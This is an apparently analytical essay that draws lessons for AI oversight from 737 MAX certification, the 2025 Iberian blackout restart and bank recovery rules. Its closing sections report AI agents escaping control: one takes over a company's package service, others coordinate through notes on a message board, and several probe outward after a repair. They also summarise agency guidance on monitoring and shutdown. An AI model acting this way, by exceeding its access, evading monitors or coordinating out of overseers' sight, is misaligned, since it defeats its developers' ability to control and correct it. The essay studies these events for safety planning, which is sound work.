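The FAA had certified every new MAX itself for four years, so its own staff had approved this one. But a final inspection can't easily find bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall. Taking back final approval from Boeing had removed a conflict of interest but hadn't put inspectors where the mistake happened. AI regulators could make the same error by insisting on approving each model's release while leaving the developer to monitor its own training runs.

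In 2024 the FAA also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing built fewer than that for much of that year, so the cap mostly kept it from speeding up again before its quality improved.

| From | Who certifies new MAX aircraft | Approved monthly production |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA | No FAA cap |
| January 2024 | FAA | 38 |
| 29 September 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks | 38 |
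| October 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks | 42 |
| May 2026 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks | 47 |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing | 47 |

AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month before the FAA's final review, and plans to wait about six months between increases. Those intervals give slow-developing problems time to appear. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* says the company has struggled to hold the new rate because wings have arrived late. Boeing is also opening a fourth MAX assembly line. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* on 23 November that the company had to pass another FAA audit before delivering aircraft from that line.

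### Giving the authority back

FAA officials had tried to return certification to Boeing in August 2023, but the door-plug accident stopped the attempt. According to View from the Wing, the transportation department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for another model, the 787, was based on three inspections.

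The second attempt was much better. The FAA and Boeing inspected aircraft from the same factories in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare what each found. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. The FAA (2026) reports eight months of "comparable production quality findings", and it returned the whole task of certifying the MAX and the 787 to Boeing on 20 July 2026 (AP, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026).

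The comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone knew whose week it was, so inspectors may have taken more care than they will later. Choosing aircraft at random, and telling inspectors only afterwards which ones the FAA would recheck, would have avoided this. Eight months is also too short for rare faults. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing would have built about 336. If one aircraft in 1,000 has a defect as serious as the missing bolts, the chance that none of the 336 has it is

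0.999^336 ≈ 0.71.

So there was probably no such defect for either side to find. The FAA's figures are evidence that Boeing's inspectors find ordinary problems as well as the FAA's own inspectors do, which is a narrower claim than saying the factory is safe.

The FAA's best argument for the return, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of assembly, where someone might notice a missing bolt before the wall covers it. The door-plug accident supports that argument, provided that the FAA moves the hours to the factory floor instead of cutting them.

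The FAA also still approves new designs itself, including the 737-10, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider authority for only three years. Because that authority expires, Boeing has to apply again, whereas the FAA would have to justify withdrawing an indefinite grant. But the FAA didn't state in its announcement what level of defects would make it take certification back sooner. A regulator that returns testing to an AI developer could publish such a level at the same time.

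## Restarting the power grid after the 2025 Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Much of the equipment that grid operators needed to restore it also ran on electricity. The operators had far less time than regulators had with the 737 MAX, which could stay grounded for 20 months because airlines had other aircraft.

The collapse began with high voltage in Spain. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further and made more of them disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's transmission operators (the companies that run high-voltage grids), explains that automatic defences in Spain and Portugal activated but couldn't stop this. Those defences disconnect customers when generation falls short, but this doesn't lower the voltage, because lines carrying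 less power push it up.

### Why operators can't simply switch a grid back on

Most power stations need electricity from the grid before they can supply any. A gas or nuclear plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate, and most solar and wind farms need a live grid to synchronize with. A *black-start* plant can start without outside power, usually by using its own batteries or a small diesel engine. Hydroelectric plants suit this job because opening a water gate takes little energy.

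Generation also has to match demand from second to second. If every switch stayed closed, the first plant to start would face the whole country's demand and shut down almost at once. Operators therefore separate the grid into pieces and build up *islands*, small grids that run on their own:

1. Staff start a black-start unit, which at first powers only its own equipment.
2. They connect it to a nearby line. An empty line raises the voltage, so they connect a short section at a time and use *shunt reactors*, coils that bring the voltage down.
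3. They connect customers in small blocks and wait after each one for the frequency and voltage to settle.
4. They send power to larger plants that can't start alone.
5. They join islands by matching their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their alternating current, then closing a switch between them.

A live grid in a neighbouring country can take the place of the first step.

European rules require operators to write their restoration plans in advance. Belgium's energy minister approved the plan of the country's transmission operator, which later published a non-confidential version (Elia, 2020). In Spain, the transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, directed the restart under its own restoration procedures, which had settled before the blackout who would be in charge of the restart order. The nuclear plants reconnected on its instructions.

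### Adding 40 megawatts

Britain's grid operator has traditionally asked black-start plants to take on demand in blocks of 35 to 50 megawatts (MW) while keeping the frequency between 47.5 and 52 hertz (50 is normal). On the day of the blackout, 40 MW was about 75,000 people's share of Spain's electricity demand.

Suppose an island has 400 MW of hydroelectric generators running. Their spinning parts store energy, typically enough to supply full output for about three seconds, so the island holds 400 × 3 = 1,200 megawatt-seconds. When the block connects, the water gates haven't yet opened any further. The extra 40 MW has to come from the spinning parts, which slow down, and the frequency starts to fall at

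50 × 40 ÷ (2 × 1,200) ≈ 0.83 hertz per second.

The lower limit is 2.5 hertz below normal. At that rate the frequency would reach it in

2.5 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 3 seconds,

which is how long the generators' automatic controls have to let in more water. With only 100 MW running, the same block would use up the margin in three quarters of a second, which is too fast for a water gate. The operator of that island would have to add about 10 MW at a time.

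If the controls respond in time, the frequency settles slightly below normal. Engineers commonly set them so that the frequency drops by 4% between no load and full load. The block is a tenth of the island's capacity, so the drop is

0.04 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.2 hertz,

and staff raise the output to return from 49.8 to 50 before they add another block.

The block may also draw more power than the operator expects. After hours without power, refrigerators and water heaters all start together, and rooftop solar panels, which had been covering part of the district's demand, wait a few minutes before reconnecting. If the 40 MW block draws 60 MW, the controls have two seconds instead of three.

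Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, which is about 640 blocks of 40 MW. If each block took five minutes to reconnect, one island would need more than two days, while eight islands working at once would need under seven hours. In practice, the blocks get larger as the islands grow. But small islands collapse easily, so an operator who starts many of them restores power faster at a greater risk of losing one.

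### The sequence in Spain and Portugal

| Spanish time | Step | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First 400-kilovolt line from France live | 11 min |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco live | 31 min |
| About 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts | About 1 h |
| 13:35 | Eastern link from France live | 1 h 2 min |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain | 2 h 57 min |
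| 16:11 | First Portuguese plant starts | 3 h 38 min |
| 17:26 | Second Portuguese plant starts | 4 h 53 min |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal live | 6 h 3 min |
| 21:35 | Southern line between Spain and Portugal live | 9 h 2 min |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid restored | 11 h 49 min |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid restored | 15 h 27 min |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | 18 h 27 min |

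Most of these times come from the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) released 11 days after the blackout, as listed in T&D World's *Expert Panel Begins Investigation into Iberian Peninsula Blackout*. The count of eight islands is from Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's factual report, and the last row is from Red Eléctrica (2025).

Spain and Portugal used opposite strategies to restart their grids. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, explains that Spain began with power from France and Morocco and then added black starts. Portugal began with black starts and later got help from Spain. Portugal had little choice, because Spain is its only neighbour by land and had lost power in the same minute. A backup that depends on a neighbour is open to common-cause failure when one event can disable both the neighbour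 and the system it backs up.

Portugal also relied on just two plants to restart its grid. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, lists 3.6 gigawatts of pumped storage there (hydroelectric plants that store energy by pumping water uphill), in a country whose record demand is about 9 gigawatts. But to restart a grid, a plant needs its own starting supply, suitable controls and a crew who have practised, as well as water behind its dam. Portugal still finished before Spain, helped by the lines from Spain and by having less than a quarter of Spain's demand to restore.

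Some of the first black-start attempts failed, and certain lines disconnected repeatedly after staff had switched them on, according to Power Peak Digest. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, explains part of the trouble in its *Informe resumen sobre los eventos y las actuaciones de las CCNN* (2026). Operators supplying the nuclear plants from hydroelectric stations often had to repeat steps because their procedures assumed a local outage rather than a completely dead grid. Chicago Center's contingency plan had the same defect. Planners can look for it by checking what each procedure assumes is still working.

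The time of full recovery depends on what counts as recovery. All of Spain's high-voltage substations were live by 04:00 on 29 April, but some customers waited longer. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, says the last supplies returned after about 17 hours, whereas Red Eléctrica was still 0.05% short of full demand after more than 18. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry treats the restoration phase as lasting until 14:36 that day, 26 hours after the collapse. A recovery time objective therefore has to specify what must recover and how much of it.

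The restoration plan of Britain's grid operator, NESO (2025), follows a national standard that calls for restoring 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Spain restored power much faster than that, but it had connections to working neighbouring grids within half an hour, which an island nation might not have.

### Which loads come first

Power plants that can't start without outside power are among the first to receive it, since each one makes the next step easier. So are the substations, control rooms and telephone links that staff use for the restoration. An earlier edition of the British plan, by National Grid ESO, lists high-priority users and the terms for reconnecting them, so control room staff don't have to argue about priorities during a blackout.

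Nuclear plants are a special case because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The blackout cut off outside power to all seven Spanish reactors. Four were running and shut down automatically, and the other three were already stopped. Emergency diesel generators started at every site, though one at Trillo failed to start and another took over its circuit. Trillo was refuelling and needed only two of its generators, so the failure didn't put it in danger.

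CSN reports that outside power returned to the plants after 5 to 15 hours. Until then, the diesels kept the reactors safe, but the plants were missing a layer of protection. Reconnecting an office district doesn't restore that layer, and the added demand could bring down a weak island, cutting off outside power to any nuclear plant it supplies.

Putting safety first still allows some ordinary customers to get power back early. Red Eléctrica announced at about 17:00 that parts of ten regions had power again, apparently before the first nuclear plant did. An island needs some demand to run steadily, and the lines to a nuclear plant may pass through several towns. Operators can also reasonably consider how long each user can last without the grid. A hospital with two days of diesel can wait until after a telephone exchange whose batteries will be flat in an hour, even though the hospital matters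 more.

OpenAI likewise moved its safety workloads first in August 2026. A developer will face the same complication as the grid operators, because no one can tell whether a rebuilt monitor works until there are agents running for it to monitor. A few low-risk workloads may therefore have to restart together with the oversight.

### The regulator's own power supply

CSN opened its emergency room at 12:35, within two minutes of the collapse, and kept it open until 03:20 the next morning. Its own generator and computers worked throughout, and it staffed its shifts despite travel and telephone problems. Resident inspectors were at every plant when the power failed and stayed until the alert ended. The inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi did not stay throughout that accident, but conditions were much easier in Spain, where no reactor was damaged.

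Communications were CSN's main difficulty. It lost contact with the plants at times, though every plant made the reports its emergency plan required, and CSN didn't need to switch to backup systems. It still concluded that it needed more channels and more varied ones. This is CSN's assessment of its own performance, but a regulator is unlikely to report a weakness in its own communications that doesn't exist.

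### Telephones that run on batteries

Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* cites an El País report that the power cut paralysed telecommunications, among other services. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours at most. A mast in Portugal with three hours of battery would have stopped working before the country restarted its first power plant. The public network therefore gets worse during a long outage, just as crews spread out and need to communicate more.

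European rules require grid operators and black-start plants to have a voice system that works for at least 24 hours without outside power, which would have covered Spain's 15 and a half hours. A British working group for NESO drew up a broader test of all the communications that black-start providers would use, including their resistance to cyberattack. Testing matters because a ten-year-old backup battery may hold much less than its rated capacity.

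Operators can lose their view of the grid as well as their phones. They normally monitor and switch distant equipment through remote-control systems known as SCADA. A 2016 review of American utilities' restoration plans left open what would happen if those systems failed. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, later studied that question separately (FERC and NERC, 2017). Without SCADA, crews have to drive to substations, work the switches by hand and report back by voice. Restoration then requires many more people and relies more on the independent phones, so a plan that considers the loss of SCADA and the loss of phones separately will underestimate both needs.

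### Keeping recovery tools independent

The means of recovery must not depend on the system being recovered. Black-start plants, separate telephones and hand-operated switches all meet this requirement. An AI developer can check its own dependencies by listing the tools its staff would use to stop agents, investigate them and restart work, then tracing what each tool needs. For example, the command that halts a workload might require a login service that responders have just shut down, and the instructions for restoring that service might be stored behind the same login.

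Some dependence always remains, often as a time limit. A diesel generator can run without the grid until its fuel runs out, and then a tanker has to reach it through streets with no traffic lights. Planners have to compare how long each tool lasts with how long recovery takes when several things go wrong.

Some connections to outside help are still worth keeping. Spain recovered faster because it could connect to France and Morocco. Those same lines had disconnected during the collapse, and the rest of Europe's grid stayed up. A useful link must disconnect quickly when trouble could spread through it and reconnect in a controlled way. An AI developer might use an outside evaluator who already has an account and a signed agreement, but whose own systems would keep working if the developer's were compromised.

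Separate tools also tend to sit unused, so their faults stay hidden. European rules require each black-start plant to prove that it can start at least every three years. Suppose such a plant develops a disabling fault once in 15 years on average, and only a test reveals it. The fault then goes unnoticed for a year and a half on average, so the plant is out of order for about

1.5 ÷ 15 = 10%

of the time. Yearly tests would reduce this to about 3%. ENTSO-E's panel made recommendations on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection, and Australia had already reached a similar view. AEMC's *System Restart Review* (2025) proposed rule changes to clarify how the country's grid operator should plan for future restorations and to strengthen the checks on whether its plan would work.

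### Where the comparison with AI stops

A grid that has lost power stays off until operators restart it, whereas AI agents that have been shut down may find another way to start. A generator that ran steadily at 40 MW in the morning will behave much the same in the afternoon, so an operator can calculate how large a block of load is safe to connect. No formula gives the number of AI agents that a developer can safely restart, because a large batch may behave differently from a small one. A separate power supply also doesn't protect oversight if the agents hold the passwords to the stop command, so AI oversight needs independent access rights as well as independent equipment.

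Engineers understood all of the grid's main components, but it still failed in a way that Europe had never seen. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the failure to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and disconnecting generators. Investigators struggled to reconstruct the blackout. Gouverneur reports that the panel had "significant difficulties" getting good data from several Spanish power companies. The Spanish committee relied on voluntary cooperation, and only one of the 67 organisations it consulted expressly agreed to have its data published. Even a mature industry with legally mandated investigations had this problem, so AI regulators should not wait for an incident to establish their right to see logs.

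A grid operator can also tell within seconds whether a step worked by checking whether the frequency recovers, while a developer might need days to find out what a batch of agents did. The developer can still restart agents in steps, but has to wait between steps for at least as long as the oversight team takes to detect trouble. If reviewers need two days to read the records of one batch, starting a larger batch the next morning is like adding load to the grid without checking the frequency.

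## Recovery deadlines in banking and services that depend on AI

Banks owe one another money that is due the same day, so their regulators measure recovery in hours. If a large bank can't send its payments by the evening, the banks expecting that money may be unable to make their own. US regulators set recovery targets to address this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. British and European rules now cover a much wider range of financial services, including those that depend on AI.

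### What New York's banks lost in 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed the World Trade Center, badly damaged a nearby telephone exchange that served the financial district, and closed the surrounding streets. US stock exchanges stayed shut until 17 September. A firm with its main and backup offices in the same area could lose both at once, and a distant backup was little use if everyone trained to run it worked in lower Manhattan. Firms also could not reliably check whether a telephone company's backup line took a separate route.

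The Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC, which regulate US banks and securities markets, set recovery targets in their *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* (2003). The targets cover *clearing and settlement*, which means working out who owes what and completing the transfer. They do not cover trading or retail banking.

The strictest target applies to core organisations, such as clearing houses, that a market can't immediately replace. They should be working again on the day of the disruption, ideally within two hours. Firms that handle at least 5% of the value in a critical market should also recover that day, ideally within four hours. A firm can't settle through a clearing house that is still down, so if the clearing house takes its full two hours, the firm has two hours left to meet its own target.

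The agencies distinguish recovery, which means completing the transactions already pending, from resumption, which means accepting new ones. Core organisations have to plan for both. AI developers could likewise set separate deadlines, one for restoring monitoring of the agents already running and a later one for accepting new workloads.

The agencies call these targets goals to plan for and test against, not "hard and fast deadlines", because a failure an hour before closing time can't be fixed within two hours on the same business day unless the markets stay open late. Later US guidance for the largest banks left the existing rules unchanged, according to RegAlert's *SR 20-24*.

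### How far away a backup has to be

The agencies judge a backup site by whether the same event could disable both it and the main site. They refused to set a minimum distance between the two. A backup shouldn't use the main site's power, water, transport or telecommunications, and it should still work if an evacuation keeps the main site's staff away.

Distance makes it harder to keep the two sites' records identical. With *synchronous* copying, a bank treats a transaction as complete only when both sites have stored it, so losing one site loses no data. But each transaction has to wait for a signal to go to the other site and back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the wait is at least

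2 × 50 ÷ 200 = 0.5 milliseconds for sites 50 km apart, and

2 × 1,000 ÷ 200 = 10 milliseconds for sites 1,000 km apart.

A program that stores one transaction at a time could handle 2,000 a second at the shorter distance but only 100 at the longer one. Handling many transactions in parallel reduces the problem, but firms told the agencies in 2003 that they could recover by the end of the day only with synchronous copying, which kept their sites fairly close together. The agencies wanted firms to add a more distant backup over time. An AI developer can do the same for agent logs by copying them instantly to a nearby server and, a few minutes later, to a distant one that different administrators control.

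Firms also objected to paying for a second workforce. The agencies allowed cheaper arrangements, such as training people in several jobs or rotating staff between sites, but a firm that planned to run both sites with the same people had to plan for them being unable to travel. The most convincing arrangement is to use both sites every day. If two offices each review half of a developer's alerts, both will have working equipment and practised staff. If one office failed, though, the other would need to halt some agents.

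Many firms rented space at outside recovery centres instead, and some warned the agencies that these centres were too few and often clustered in the same places. A shared backup is cheap because its customers don't expect to need it at the same time, but a citywide disaster can make them all need it on the same day. AI companies that share a spare monitoring system would face the same problem if a flaw in a widely used model affected all of them.

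The agencies also asked firms to test their backup sites against one another's. Two firms that each have a main site and a backup site have four possible connections between them, and ordinary business uses only the one between the main sites.

### Limits based on harm

British regulators start from the harm that a disruption causes. A financial firm must list its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the most disruption it can accept. It must then map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) dates the full duty to 2025, when a transitional period ended.

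A firm can meet a recovery time objective for a server while its customers still can't pay their bills. It would be in breach of its impact tolerance, because that covers the whole service. But firms set their own tolerances and have a reason to choose generous ones.

An AI developer could set a tolerance for its monitoring in unreviewed actions instead of hours. Suppose it accepts at most 10,000, and each agent acts six times a minute. With 200 agents running, it has to restore the monitoring or stop the agents within

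10,000 ÷ (200 × 6) ≈ 8.3 minutes.

With 2,000 agents, it has 50 seconds. If the deadline stayed fixed at eight minutes, that growth would allow ten times as many unreviewed actions without anyone having decided to allow them.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their resilience and control their dependence on suppliers, and it puts the most critical technology suppliers under direct oversight. Shelby explains that an AI system supporting a financial service comes under these rules like any other technology. The EU's AI Act mainly deals with whether a system is safe and fair, and its main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

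No single bank can see how many others depend on its supplier, so Britain also has a regime for *critical third parties*. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). The designated companies belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They have to assess their own compliance every year. Banks keep all their own duties, and from 2027 they will have to report more about their suppliers (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

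In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first list covered cloud computing well but included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Shelby's framework for AI

About three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI by late 2024, in a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that Shelby cites. He argues that firms often check whether an AI system is accurate and fair without asking how they would manage if it stopped. His framework has five steps:

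1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including any inside purchased software.
2. Rate how much the service needs each component and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as outages.
4. Pay for a fallback, staff it and rehearse it.
5. Add up how much the firm depends on each supplier across all its services.

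For the second step, Shelby calls a component *substitutable* if another model or supplier could take over within a reasonable time, *degradable* if the service could run in a reduced form without it, and *irreducible* if it has no workable fallback. Combining these ratings with the component's importance gives four tiers.

| Tier | Importance to the service | Can the firm do without it? | What Shelby recommends |
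|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Yes, with another supplier or a reduced service | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | No | Watch for the component spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Yes, with another supplier | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Tier 2 combines two different kinds of backup. A second AI supplier can probably handle the full workload but may have the same flaw as the first. A manual process is less likely to share the flaw but can rarely handle the same volume. Firms would do better to record which kind they have.

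Shelby's most important claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A firm that names human review as its fallback needs enough reviewers who can do the work without AI and who practise doing so. Otherwise Shelby would treat the component as irreducible, even if the firm's records list a fallback. The FAA's spare control centre in Atlantic City supports his claim, because in 2014 it was ready only on paper.

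Shelby applies the proposed framework to three invented examples but doesn't measure whether firms that use it recover faster. The ratings also depend on judgement, and he suggests that a numerical score based on the time and effort needed to replace a component would be better.

### A bank with one fraud-checking supplier

A hypothetical bank handles 600,000 payments a day, or 25,000 an hour. An outside supplier's AI model checks every payment for fraud and flags 0.4%, or 100 an hour. The bank's analysts can review 125 flagged payments an hour. Before it bought the model, the bank used fixed rules that flagged 2% of payments and caught fewer frauds.

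The model is important to the payments service. If the bank has scrapped the old rules, the model belongs in Tier 1, because when the supplier fails the bank can only let every payment through unchecked or hold them all. If the bank has kept the rules up to date, the model appears to belong in Tier 2.

Whether it really does depends on the analysts. The rules would flag

25,000 × 0.02 = 500 payments an hour,

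and the analysts can still review only 125, so the queue grows by 375 an hour. A payment flagged *t* hours after the switch has to wait

375*t* ÷ 125 = 3*t* hours.

Suppose the bank's tolerance is that no genuine customer waits more than four hours. Any payment flagged more than 80 minutes (4 ÷ 3 hours) after the switch will wait longer than that, so the bank has only 80 minutes to reduce the number of payments its staff must check.

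The bank could do this by applying the rules only to payments to people the customer has never paid before. If those are a fifth of all payments, and the rules flag the same share of them as of other payments, the analysts would again receive 100 flagged payments an hour. They would need about 20 hours to clear the 500 already waiting. Meanwhile, the other four fifths of payments would go through unchecked. When the FAA was short of supervision in 2014 and 2025, it reduced traffic. This bank would instead keep handling the same volume of payments with less supervision, so it should limit how long this can last or cap the size of unchecked payments.

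The supplier can also fail without an outage. Suppose the model normally catches 80% of frauds, but only 60% after an update. Payments still go through on time, and the bank may not learn of the extra frauds until customers complain weeks later. Shelby recommends regularly giving the model test cases with known answers. If the bank submits 200 known frauds a day, a model working normally will catch about 160, and will catch 145 or fewer on only two or three days a year. If the rate fell to 60%, the model would catch about 120, and an alarm set at 145 would almost certainly go off on the first day. If the rate fell only to 75%, the alarm would go off on about 23% of days, and the bank would probably need several days to notice.

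These tests cover only the kinds of fraud the bank knows about. Shelby also accepts that such decline is harder to detect when a bank uses a model through a supplier's interface, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

In the fifth step, the bank may find that its customer-service assistant uses the same supplier. An outage would then delay payments and disable the assistant just when customers want to know where their money is. Hiring a second supplier helps only if the two don't run on the same cloud service or underlying model. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that shared AI supply chains can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. The bank can ask both suppliers what they depend on and require them by contract to report any changes.

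An attacker might also cause the outage in order to commit fraud during it. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned firms that the most advanced AI models were already better at hacking than a skilled person. The bank should therefore rehearse its fallback with more attempted fraud than it sees on a normal day.

### Whether people keep the skills

The bank's fallback also requires analysts who can recognise a suspicious payment without the model. The most direct evidence on whether people keep such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

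Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

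Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

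However, this was an observational study, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they hurried. She adds that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random.

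Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because using AI makes the same doctors worse when they work without it. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

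Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may just have paid less attention on days without AI, which fits Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that people who rely on it become less focused and motivated. A fallback could still work after a lapse in attention if people quickly readjust, but people who have lost a skill need retraining.

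### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted patients with a growth of at least 5 mm, because doctors can record this without waiting for laboratory results.

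| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In both groups, chance could explain the difference between results before and after AI, but the study could have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the study, with an average of almost a year and a half between the first and last phases, and this could have hidden some loss of skill.

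Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. The effect may therefore fade once people no longer expect help. If so, a bank's analysts would perform worst in the first hours of an outage, just as the queue starts to grow, and would improve later.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. It followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Working both with and without AI therefore doesn't always make people worse. But Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve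 for many reasons over three years.

Researchers haven't settled whether using AI erodes clinicians' skills. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Mori told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that there is no established remedy.

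In the Norwegian results, the less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, but after accounting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no lasting gain. People who have always reviewed alerts with an AI filter may never have learned to work without one, so new reviewers need some training without it.

Colonoscopy is a visual task, and nobody knows how well these results apply to fraud analysts or to people who review AI agents' actions. A bank or developer can test its own staff by giving them shifts without AI and adding cases with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, it needs about

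(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 cases

in each of the two periods it compares. Twenty reviewers could do this with 15 cases each, which would measure the team but say little about any one person. If the test shows a fall, the organisation should plan for a slower or less accurate fallback until its staff have retrained, and reduce the amount of work it expects them to check.

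## Rules and guidance for AI developers after an incident

Bank regulators set deadlines for restoring payments, but AI developers have no comparable deadline for restoring their monitoring. Until October 2026, they also had little official advice on when to restart agents that had got out of control.

On 16 October, 15 days after OpenAI resumed training its most capable models, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for managing AI incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies are NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. They use "super intelligence" to mean AI because a recent executive order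 directs them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Why the AI system is the source

Under the agencies' definition, a control incident can involve an agent breaching its operator's implicit limits. For example, if an agent told to attack practice targets took control of the company's own package service, that would count even if no written instruction prohibited it.

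US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which a computer system or its information is the target, while a control incident is one in which an AI system is the source. One event can be both. July's intrusion, for example, was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without hacking, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves physical equipment.

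If a system was only a target, responders can remove the intruder, repair the damage and reopen, but if the AI system was the source of the incident, repairing the damage leaves the cause in place. This happened when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July.

The agent's actions must also be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. This excludes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The distinction is reasonable for sorting incidents afterwards, but responders often can't tell at first whether an attacker is involved, so they should stop the agent before classifying the event. The July message board is a harder case, because some agents may have acted on notes that other agents left. It makes sense to count these actions as uninstructed too, since no person directed the agents that wrote the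 notes.

The agencies count an event as a near-miss if it presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The three failed requests to outside addresses on 6 July fit this definition. They showed that something was still trying to reach the internet through the repaired service a day before the evaluations resumed. A developer that counts only successful escapes would record those requests as proof that the repair worked.

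### The ten practices

| Stage | Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents little access, restrict their networks and build fast ways to stop them |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Set severity criteria, run drills, use outside auditors and assess risk before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, its host machine and the network |
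| Detect | 4. Checking the monitors | Test them by attacking them, and keep agents away from them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its environment and tamper-resistant logs |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild, test the controls and record the decision to restart |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
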